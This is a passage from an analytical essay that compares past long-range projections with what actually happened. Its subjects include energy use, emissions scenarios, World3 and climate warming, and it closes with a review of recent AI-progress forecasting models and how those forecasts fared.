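In 2007 the US Congress debated whether to renew a law under which the government shares the cost of insured losses from terrorism. A RAND study used scenario discovery to identify the most important of more than a dozen uncertain inputs, including the probability of a large attack and how much compensation the government would pay to people without insurance. A supporter of renewal cited the study in the Senate, while opponents called it "insidious". Lempert and colleagues think it usefully informed the debate. Politicians did notice it,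 but their reactions also show that scenarios without agreed probabilities can be as contentious as forecasts.

Other applications include Louisiana's coastal plan, the Dutch delta plan and coordinated planning among water agencies in North Carolina. The method's developers wrote in Scientific American that companies such as Volvo had used their techniques to plan strategy. These examples show that organisations find the method attractive enough to try, but not that it works.

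Two reviews suggest that it has had less influence on ordinary planning. *Lost in Projection* examined how climate risk assessments handle uncertainty. It found that 53.8 per cent of the assessments' general descriptions recognised deep uncertainty, but only two assessments, or 8.3 per cent, carried it through to decisions about adaptation. One was Gibraltar's, which based its plans on the territory's vulnerability instead of on a single emissions scenario.

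*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* discusses a related method, in which planners map out sequences of measures and the points at which they would switch from one to another. It quotes an earlier review of research on adapting to climate change, which concluded that this research had improved understanding and informed planning but had "not yet had a large impact" on the implementation of plans. That conclusion covers adaptation research in general, so it does not show that robust methods are less effective than others.

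### Whether users decide better

There is little evidence that these methods improve the outcomes of decisions. The experiments by Parker and colleagues showed which scenarios users preferred, but not whether they chose better plans. The case studies have no comparison groups, and the people who report them usually took part in the work.

Better evidence would be hard to collect for decisions that last for decades. If the company builds the middle line and demand turns out to be 10, it will have spent 30 more than necessary. That alone would not show that the choice was unreasonable, because a robust method is meant to do tolerably well in many different futures. Researchers would need to follow many similar decisions, some made with forecasts and some with robust methods, and wait for the results.

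A laboratory test could give an answer sooner. Researchers could randomly divide experienced planners into two groups, give one group probabilities and the other a table of regrets, and compare how their plans performed in futures that neither group had seen. The choice of futures could bias the result, because drawing them from the distribution given to the first group would favor that group, while choosing mainly extreme futures would favor the second. A fair test would have to include cases in which the stated probabilities were wrong by about as much as experts' probabilities usually are.

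In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that the approach can help repair the "fractured conversations" between policy experts, decision-makers and the public. The Colorado workshops offer some support, since the states and other groups examined the same set of futures together. But there is more evidence that the approach helps repair conversations than that it leads to better choices.

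## How past long-range projections compared with what happened

It is hard to test whether scenarios lead to better decisions, but researchers can compare old projections with what happened, because many of the years they covered have now passed. A projection can miss because analysts gave the model wrong inputs, such as too high a rate of economic growth, or because the model's equations did not describe the world. Researchers can separate these causes by rerunning the old model with the inputs that actually occurred. Any error that remains comes from the equations rather than the inputs.

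### American energy use in 2000

Energy forecasters of the 1970s often chose 2000 as their end point because it was a round number. Craig and colleagues compared the outcome with dozens of these forecasts, which the US Department of Energy had collected. In 2000 the country used about 103 exajoules of primary energy, which is energy as it comes from nature, before power stations turn some of it into electricity. This was at the very bottom of the collected forecasts and lower than almost any forecaster had considered plausible. Four of the best-known forecasts were:

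| Forecast | Year made | Exajoules in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 95% too high |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

The oldest forecast had the smallest error, although it looked furthest ahead.

Dupree and West produced the last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo. Energy use had risen in step with the economy for several decades, and they expected it to keep growing at 3.6 per cent a year. Over 28 years, that rate would have multiplied energy use by 2.7, from an implied starting level of about 75 exajoules to about 200. Actual growth from that level averaged only about 1.2 per cent a year. The embargo drew attention to efficiency, and energy use stopped rising in step with the economy.

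Electricity forecasts failed in a similar way. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of energy used to generate electricity had grown by 2.6 per cent a year for decades. Continuing the trend gave a share of 50 per cent in 2000, but the actual share was 33 per cent. The trend would have passed 100 per cent in about 2027, so testing it with extreme values would have shown that it had to end, though not when. Forecasts of fast growth in demand and optimistic cost estimates encouraged power companies to order nuclear plants, but new orders had stopped by the 1980s.

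The forecast by Hudson and Jorgenson is the most informative because the energy prices they assumed were close to the actual averages. They assumed that oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, but their model still overestimated energy use by more than 60 per cent. Craig and colleagues cite later work by Sanstad and others, who found that models of this type gave the right consumption for 2000 only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad's explanation is that the models could not represent how technology improves in response to economic events.

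In 1976, Amory Lovins, a physicist who argued for efficiency and renewable energy, described a "soft path" in which total energy use in 2000 was almost exactly what it turned out to be. He meant to show that such a future was feasible, not to predict it.

### Official American outlooks since 2005

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, publishes projections in its Annual Energy Outlook. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares editions since 2005 with what followed, so the longest horizon it can check is about twenty years. Each edition has a main "Reference case" and several alternatives, with faster economic growth or cheaper oil, for example. The outcomes differed from the Reference case as follows:

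| Quantity | Outcome | Main causes, according to EIA |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | Lower | New efficiency rules, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, a shift to less energy-intensive work |
| Coal use | Lower | Cheap gas, environmental rules |
| Gas production | Higher | Better methods of drilling for shale gas |
| Crude oil production | Higher | The same advances in drilling |
| Wind and solar power | Higher | Falling costs, renewed tax credits, state rules |
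| Nuclear power | Close | Decisions about individual plants pushed it above or below |

Part of the error in EIA's solar projections comes from its Reference case, which assumes that current laws stay the same and that tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, so the projections were conditional on a policy that did not happen, and an official who read them as forecasts was misusing them. But after several extensions, EIA could easily have added a run in which the credits continued.

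EIA's underestimate of how far solar panel costs would fall is a different kind of error, because it did not come from assuming that current laws would continue. EIA also publishes cases with cheaper low-carbon technology, but its discussion of solar power compares the outcome only with the Reference case.

Gas production rose faster than in nearly all of EIA's cases, and EIA found that in some years it exceeded even the case that assumed plentiful resources and rapid technical progress. The alternative cases were even less useful for coal, because those with high economic growth projected more coal use than the Reference case did, and many of them were therefore further from actual use.

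### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* presented 12 scenarios for 1900 to 2100. Its model, World3, links population, capital, farming, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In the "standard run", growth continues until resources run short, and then industry and population collapse. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. A third scenario assumes very broad use of new technology, which postpones the decline. In a fourth, deliberate changes in society lead to a stable world.

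Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, points out that *The Limits to Growth* did not predict collapse by 2000, although many people believe it did. Turner compared the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. An update in 2012 reached the same conclusion. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington used a 2005 version of the model and found that the data were closest to two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with broad use of technology.

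These matches are weak evidence about whether a collapse is coming. For several quantities, the scenarios do not differ much until after 2020, so earlier data cannot distinguish between them. The doubled-resources and technology scenarios fitted about equally well, although the first ends in a steep decline and the second in a moderate one.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to fit newer data. They measured the error for each quantity as

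√(Σ(model − data)² / N) / (mean of the data)

where N is the number of years. They allowed 35 parameters to vary, at first between half and one and a half times their original values. A program tried 60 steps for each parameter, kept the set with the lowest total error and repeated the search around it.

Recalibration reduced the total error by 18 per cent, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The fit improved for five of the eight quantities, including industrial output and pollution, but worsened for food, resources and human welfare. The recalibrated model still produced overshoot and collapse, with peaks that were higher and came a few years later than in the standard run.

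This is weak support for the original warning. Nebel and colleagues used all the available data to choose the parameters, which left none for an independent test. Some of the data were also rough substitutes, such as carbon dioxide concentration for all pollution and an education index for all services. Above all, they changed the parameters but kept the equations that critics had objected to in the 1970s, in which industry draws on a fixed stock of resources. Craig and colleagues report that the tendency to collapse disappeared when modellers added innovation and substitution between resources.

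In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that England would decline whether it burned its coal quickly and prospered greatly or burned it slowly and prospered less. He had good geological data, but his conclusion failed because people found oil and developed other technologies. A better estimate of the coal reserves would not have helped him foresee these changes.

### Emissions scenarios against actual emissions

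The IPCC's reports have drawn on four generations of emissions scenarios, published in 1990, 1992, 2000 and the 2010s. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared them with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. Emissions grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2018. They stayed within the ranges of the three later sets, usually near the middle, but rose above the 1990 range after 2000. The 1990 set had no high-emissions scenario, and three of its four scenarios assumed lower emissions or new policies.

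The errors were larger for individual regions and energy sources than for global totals. The 1992 and 2000 scenarios underestimated growth in emissions outside the OECD. Inside the OECD, emissions followed the low end of the 1992 range and fell below the ranges of the next two sets of scenarios. The 1992 scenarios projected that non-fossil energy would grow by 2.8 to 4.9 per cent a year, but it grew by only 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2017.

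Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2021) judged the newer scenarios less favourably in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*. They examined "baseline" scenarios, which assume that governments adopt no new climate policies. From 2005 to 2017, emissions grew more slowly than in 83 per cent of the baselines collected for the IPCC's 2014 report and 73 per cent of those collected for the next report.

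To find the cause, they used the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × emissions per unit of energy

Because the factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add up. If modellers overestimate growth in output per person by half a percentage point a year and get everything else right, projected emissions will be about 6 per cent too high after 12 years. Burgess and colleagues found that most of the gap came from output per person. In the OECD, leaving out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009 nearly removed this error. In most other regions it made little difference, so the crisis does not explain the error everywhere.

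The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Pedersen and colleagues cover nearly thirty years and also find emissions near the low end of the newest baselines after 2010. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012 and slowly before and after. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, note that such periods of fast and slow growth had led critics to call the scenarios too low at one time and too high at another. Twelve years of slow growth is therefore limited evidence about emissions over the rest of the century.

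Climate modellers have narrowed the range of emissions scenarios for their next round of experiments (CMIP7). In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge the highest emissions in the previous set implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. They also drop the lowest emissions paths, which require cuts in the 2020s that have not happened. According to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the new set gives warming of 1.6 to 3.3 degrees Celsius in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 degrees before. The top of the range was between 4.6 and 4.9 degrees in the three previous rounds.

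These figures are central estimates of how the climate would respond to each path. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the scenario modellers' consortium, warns that warming could still exceed 4 degrees by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give probabilities, although they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They add that views on plausibility change and that the real future may lie outside their range.

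In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (2026), Roger Pielke Jr., one of Burgess's co-authors, keeps only scenarios consistent with recent emissions and near-term energy outlooks. Their median warming in 2100 is 2.1°C, and none has a central estimate above 3°C. This is a sensible way to discard scenarios that have already proved wrong, but it is a poor guard against surprises because it relies on energy outlooks, and US outlooks missed shale gas and the growth of solar power.

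### American losses in the Gulf War

Forecasts can be wrong even when they look only a few months ahead. About 150 Americans died in combat in the 1991 war against Iraq, far fewer than analysts had estimated in 1990, though Davis maintained that many of the estimates were upper bounds.

If the projected losses were meant as upper bounds, the low actual losses did not contradict them. But an upper bound without a lower figure rules out very little, and officials deciding whether to go to war needed to know how far below it losses might fall. Analysts could have varied the fighting quality of the Iraqi troops as an input, but they could not have tested it beforehand because it depended on how those soldiers would behave under attack.

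### Warming, where the physics stays the same

Physical climate models differ because the laws that govern heat and air do not change with new inventions. A 2020 paper by Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007 with the observed warming. Ten agreed to within the margin of error.

They then asked how the other seven had gone wrong. A climate projection depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which physics cannot predict, so they compared projected and observed warming per unit of "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance that causes the warming. Suppose a model projected 0.9 degrees of warming from a forcing of 1.5 watts per square metre, but the forcing was only 1.0 and the world warmed by 0.6 degrees. The projected warming was 50 per cent too high, but the model was exactly right that each watt per square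 metre would cause 0.6 degrees of warming. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming, mainly because emissions of methane and of the gases then used in refrigerators grew less than assumed, although the physics was roughly right. Hudson and Jorgenson's energy model, by contrast, failed even with accurate prices, so the fault was in the model itself.

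The comparison between past climate projections and observations covers a few decades and about one degree of warming. It is good evidence for projections of moderate warming and weaker evidence for a world three or four degrees hotter, where parts of the climate may respond differently.

### How often the outcome left the range

A central projection will nearly always be wrong to some degree. For scenario analysis, it matters more whether the outcome fell within the full set of futures on offer:

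| Projections | Quantity | Where the outcome fell |
|---|---|---|
| US forecasts of the 1970s | Energy use in 2000 | At the bottom edge |
| EIA cases since 2005 | Gas production | Above the high-supply case in some years |
| IPCC scenarios, 1990 | Global emissions | Above the range after 2000 |
| IPCC scenarios, 1992 | Global emissions | Inside |
| IPCC scenarios, 1992 | Growth of non-fossil energy | Below the range |
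| IPCC scenarios, 2000 | Global emissions | Inside |
| IPCC scenarios, 2000 | OECD emissions | Below the range |
| Baselines of the 2010s | Global emissions | Inside, near the low end |
| Baselines of the 2010s | OECD emissions | Below the range |

The outcome fell outside the projected range at least some of the time in five of the nine comparisons, and lay at its edge in a sixth. That is too often for planners to treat the highest and lowest scenarios as limits. These counts don't give a general failure rate, because the comparisons overlap and are not a random sample of all past projections.

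The American forecasts for 2000 also differ from the rest in being mostly separate best guesses by different teams. Such a collection is likely to cover a narrower range than a set of scenarios that one team has deliberately spread out. All the teams had lived through the same decades of rapid growth, so they tended to make the same mistake.

Asking experts which forecasts were plausible would not have corrected the forecasts' errors. Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which Martin Greenberger and others asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade studies from the 1970s. Specialists who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins' soft path an E, the lowest grade, for analytical quality, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus. A panel drawn from the first group would probably have rejected the scenario that came closest on total energy use.

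Analysts can ensure that a range includes the outcome by making it very wide, such as 1.8 to 270.4 in the electricity example, but a range that wide does not help the company decide which line to build.

### Wrong inputs or a changed structure

Some of these errors clearly came from inputs. The emissions modellers assumed too much economic growth, and EIA assumed that tax credits would expire. Analysts could have covered both errors by running the same models with other values. Hudson and Jorgenson's model, Starr's electricity trend and Jevons' argument about coal had structural errors, which better values for the existing inputs would not have fixed.

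Shale gas is harder to classify. EIA's model had inputs for the size of gas resources and the pace of technical progress, and the agency varied both. In some years the outcome still exceeded the most favourable case. Wider ranges for these inputs might have helped, but more runs within the same ranges would not have.

Whether an error is structural or comes from an uncertain input also depends on how the modeller writes the equations. Suppose that an analyst in 1972 starts from energy use of 75 exajoules, expects the economy to grow by 3 per cent a year and makes energy use proportional to output. Every run with that growth rate gives 172 exajoules after 28 years, compared with the actual 103. Now suppose that the analyst lets the energy needed per unit of output fall by 0 to 2 per cent a year. The results then range from 172 down to 97, which includes the actual figure, because the second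 model treats as an uncertain input a change that the first left out of its structure.

The extra term is easy to write down but was hard to think of in 1972, when decades of data seemed to show that energy and output moved together. The example supports the advice to include several model structures in an ensemble, and also shows why that advice is difficult to follow.

An ensemble can include the right outcome for the wrong reason. If the modellers of 1980 had tried energy prices several times higher than they expected, some of their runs would have matched actual consumption in 2000. A planner who studied those runs would have concluded that low energy use required very expensive energy. In fact, prices were moderate, so the planner would have been wrong to watch for high prices as the sign of low consumption.

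Sometimes a forecast is accurate and the surprise comes from outside the model. The California Energy Commission's forecasts since 1988 had usually been within 5 per cent of peak demand and tended to be too high. Yet when the state suffered repeated power cuts in 2000 and 2001, many people blamed the Commission for failing to foresee the growth in demand. The crisis had causes that better runs of the demand model would not have revealed: a dry winter that reduced hydroelectric power, growing demand in neighbouring states, several power stations closing at once, and market rules that sellers could exploit.

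Elaborate models have not reliably outperformed simple ones. Craig and colleagues cite a review of American power companies' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which found that statistical models of the economy were no more accurate than extended trends and judgement. Will Keepin, a visiting researcher at an international institute in Austria, almost exactly reproduced the results of a multimillion-dollar energy study with a hand calculator and some of the study's main assumptions, which showed that the large model had added little to what its builders put in.

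### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A close match between projection and outcome can also mislead. The 1963 study by Resources for the Future, an American research organisation, gave almost the right figure for energy use in 1980. It had assumed steady growth, but actual growth was faster in the 1960s and much slower after the embargo, and by 1980 the two errors had cancelled out. A reviewer in that year might have praised the model, but its projection for 2000 was 37 per cent too high.

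Lovins' projection matched actual energy use in 2000 because his falling curve happened to cross the rising line of actual use near that date. Actual use had grown from 87 exajoules in 1990 to 103 in 2000. His scenario also had no nuclear power in 2000 and about a quarter of energy coming from renewable sources, whereas nuclear plants were still running and renewables supplied 7 per cent. Lovins had, however, seen better than his rivals how much efficiency could do.

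Global emissions stayed close to the middle scenarios partly because growth was higher than expected in poorer countries and lower in rich ones. The EIA's electricity price projections were likewise about right, although it usually overestimated gas and coal prices. Reviewers can look for offsetting errors like these by checking the parts as well as the total, and several dates instead of one.

### Which projections get checked

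Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters seldom look back at their own work. They describe as exceptional a retrospective by Hans Landsberg, who returned after two decades to the 1963 study he had led and explained its lucky result for 1980. Most projections get no such review, and those that do are often famous for failing badly, as the forecasts of the 1970s did, or for seeming prophetic.

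Shell's oil scenarios succeeded in helping the company respond more readily to the 1973 oil embargo, though they were not meant as predictions. But many companies have written scenarios, and people retell the ones that later came true. To know how often scenarios prepare a company for a shock, researchers would also need to study the ones that were forgotten.

Dozens of energy forecasts for 2000 were too high, but most of them missed the same change in how the economy used energy. Counting each one as an independent test can therefore be misleading, because together they are closer to a single test.

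Regular reviews by an agency are better evidence, because the agency cannot wait to see which projections turn out to be interesting before deciding to review them. EIA has released a data file with selected quantities from most of its cases since 2005, so outsiders can count how often the outcome fell outside the range. But the agency chose the quantities, and a 2005 projection for 2045 cannot be checked until then.

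## Models of AI progress as a current case

Researchers can check many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) within a year or two, but they will have to wait two decades to fully check an energy projection for 2045. AI is also changing quickly while people model it. Some of the best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might overtake human researchers during 2027.

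*AI 2027* reads like a scenario, but its writers called it their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that progress would be slower in about four out of five futures.

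### How the AI Futures Model works

The project now uses a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company triples its training computation and doubles its software's efficiency, effective compute rises sixfold.

The equations form a loop. As effective compute grows, AI systems take over more of the coding and get better at "research taste", the skill of choosing useful experiments. This speeds up research, which makes the software more efficient and raises effective compute again. The loop is held back because improvements get harder to find and because experiments need computer chips as well as ideas.

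The model gives dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so capable at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

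The modellers are unsure of many inputs, so they give each one a probability distribution. The computer draws a value from each distribution and calculates one possible history, then repeats this many times. The share of runs that reach a milestone by a certain date is the model's probability of reaching it by then. In the Delft influenza study, such shares were not probabilities because the researchers had sampled evenly across wide ranges. In the AI models, the distributions express what a forecaster believes, so two forecasters can get different dates from the same equations.

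### Which assumptions move the dates

The first version of the model relied on measurements of AI systems' "time horizon" by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes about half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge two "huge weaknesses" in using this measure. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

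A simplified calculation shows how much these two assumptions matter. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it doubled about every 135, as ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. These doubling times are about 7 and 4.4 months. With a constant doubling time D, a rise from 12 hours to H hours takes

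D × log₂(H / 12)

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table gives the number of months from early 2026:

| Horizon required | 7 months, constant | 7 months, then shrinking | 4.4 months, constant | 4.4 months, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 52 | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| 100 working years | 98 | 54 | 62 | 34 |
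| Unlimited | Never | 70 | Never | 44 |

Starting from the same measurement, the time needed to reach a finite horizon ranges from two years to more than eight. The measurement is also uncertain, because METR's test has few very long tasks. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 25 months at the slower pace.

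Changes to these inputs have moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts considerably. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The reasons included a shorter doubling time and a change in the time horizon required for the milestone.

By August 2026 the project preferred another method, based on coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is 1.5 today and the threshold for an Automated Coder is 5, uplift minus 1 must grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings. Raising the threshold to 9 adds only one more, so a mistake about the threshold matters less than a mistake about the doubling time.

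Uplift is hard to measure, however. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed that they had worked 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since, but the trial is still a reason to distrust programmers' estimates of their own speed.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

An earlier timeline model accompanied *AI 2027*. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and mainly criticised its faster-than-exponential curve. Each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last, as in the table above. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever its starting value.

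titotal argued that people should not base decisions on a model without a strong conceptual justification or a test against existing data, and found that this one had neither. Some of its curves matched past data poorly, and it treated some influential inputs as if their values were certain. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, checked the critique for errors before publication and released an improved model that met some of the objections. titotal thought that most of them still stood.

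Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed where the forecasts came from and let people like titotal find faults. Another participant answered that a poor model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and describes titotal as too strict in places. A poor match is a real fault in a model that is justified by extending a trend. But there is a conceptual reason to expect some acceleration. An AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. This supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but it does not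 establish when the curve will bend or justify the figure of 10 per cent.

*The practical value of flawed models* largely accepts the criticism but defends using such models. Its author had already run the simulation with the probability of faster-than-exponential growth set to about zero. When the code is public, anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and rerun the model, which is a practical advantage over a date that an expert predicts without explanation.

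### The forecast of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its systems. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

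Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. This fits a multiplicative reading of METR's figures, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation with METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4.

The estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution assumed the fastest progress, had put the chance of a figure of 1.7 or more in November below 4 per cent, and the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

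They arrived at these forecasts by weighing several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in uplift per point of an AI capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
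| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on figures from one company.

The last method filters runs much as Beven and Lane do for river models. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's distributions would have passed the filter. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a figure of 1.2 for May 2026, which implied slower growth and so moved the dates later.

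Filtering the runs in this way assumes that the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. A surprise of this size is also evidence against the equations. Suppose a reader was 90 per cent confident in the equations, and thought a figure of at least 1.7 had an even chance if they were wrong. The probability that the equations are right and the figure is this high is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, and the probability that they are wrong and it is this high is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After the surprise, the reader should think it 58 per cent likely that the equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues consider changes to the model as well as its parameters, but say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it had failed.

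*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, offers another explanation for the acceleration. It points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may only have been catching up with a change in training methods, in which case this was a single jump and progress need not keep accelerating. The forecast would still partly hold, because extending the recent pace without further acceleration also gives a date in 2027.

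In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then became less comfortable with them. He thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He also argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Moving from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance at everything may require data from other fields that AI companies cannot easily collect. This is a good objection to the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but it does not affect the earlier milestone.

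Another criticism is that benchmarks overstate AI's time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress even at the faster pace of 2025. A constant gap would only delay the predicted dates, but Naam reports that the gap is widening.

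### The RAND study of 2026

RAND, where Bankes and Hodges had worked, returned to the subject of uncertain models in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed the work and checked the facts and citations.

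The study reviews four ways to forecast AGI: expert surveys, prediction markets and similar platforms, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. It treats technology companies' large investments as an indirect signal. Those companies also make some of the boldest forecasts, so their spending is not independent confirmation.

Survey forecasts of AI progress already look old. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Their median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 30 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these famous open problems in mathematics, on the equations of fluid flow.

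The chapter on validation explains why nobody can yet say how reliable these methods are. AGI has not arrived, so forecasts of when it will arrive cannot yet be scored. Skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. AI systems soon reach the top of a benchmark, and test questions leak into their training data. Outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the influential models. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, but predictions of particular dates as weak.

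In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts to rank research topics, and the experts put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities.

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging instead of debating exact probabilities. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also advise officials to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. The advice works best when there is time to watch for such signs. They admit that on the shortest timelines, many of their proposed preparations would come too late.

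### How recent forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

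| Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Tasks of 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
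| Todd | 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming test by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so most people were further from the actual results. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 questions from an earlier tournament, in 2022, that have since been settled. Superforecasters again underestimated AI's test scores the most.

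Some of the errors were overestimates of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt found that progress that year had been slower than in the very fast case, in which AI might have reached an 8-hour time horizon by then.

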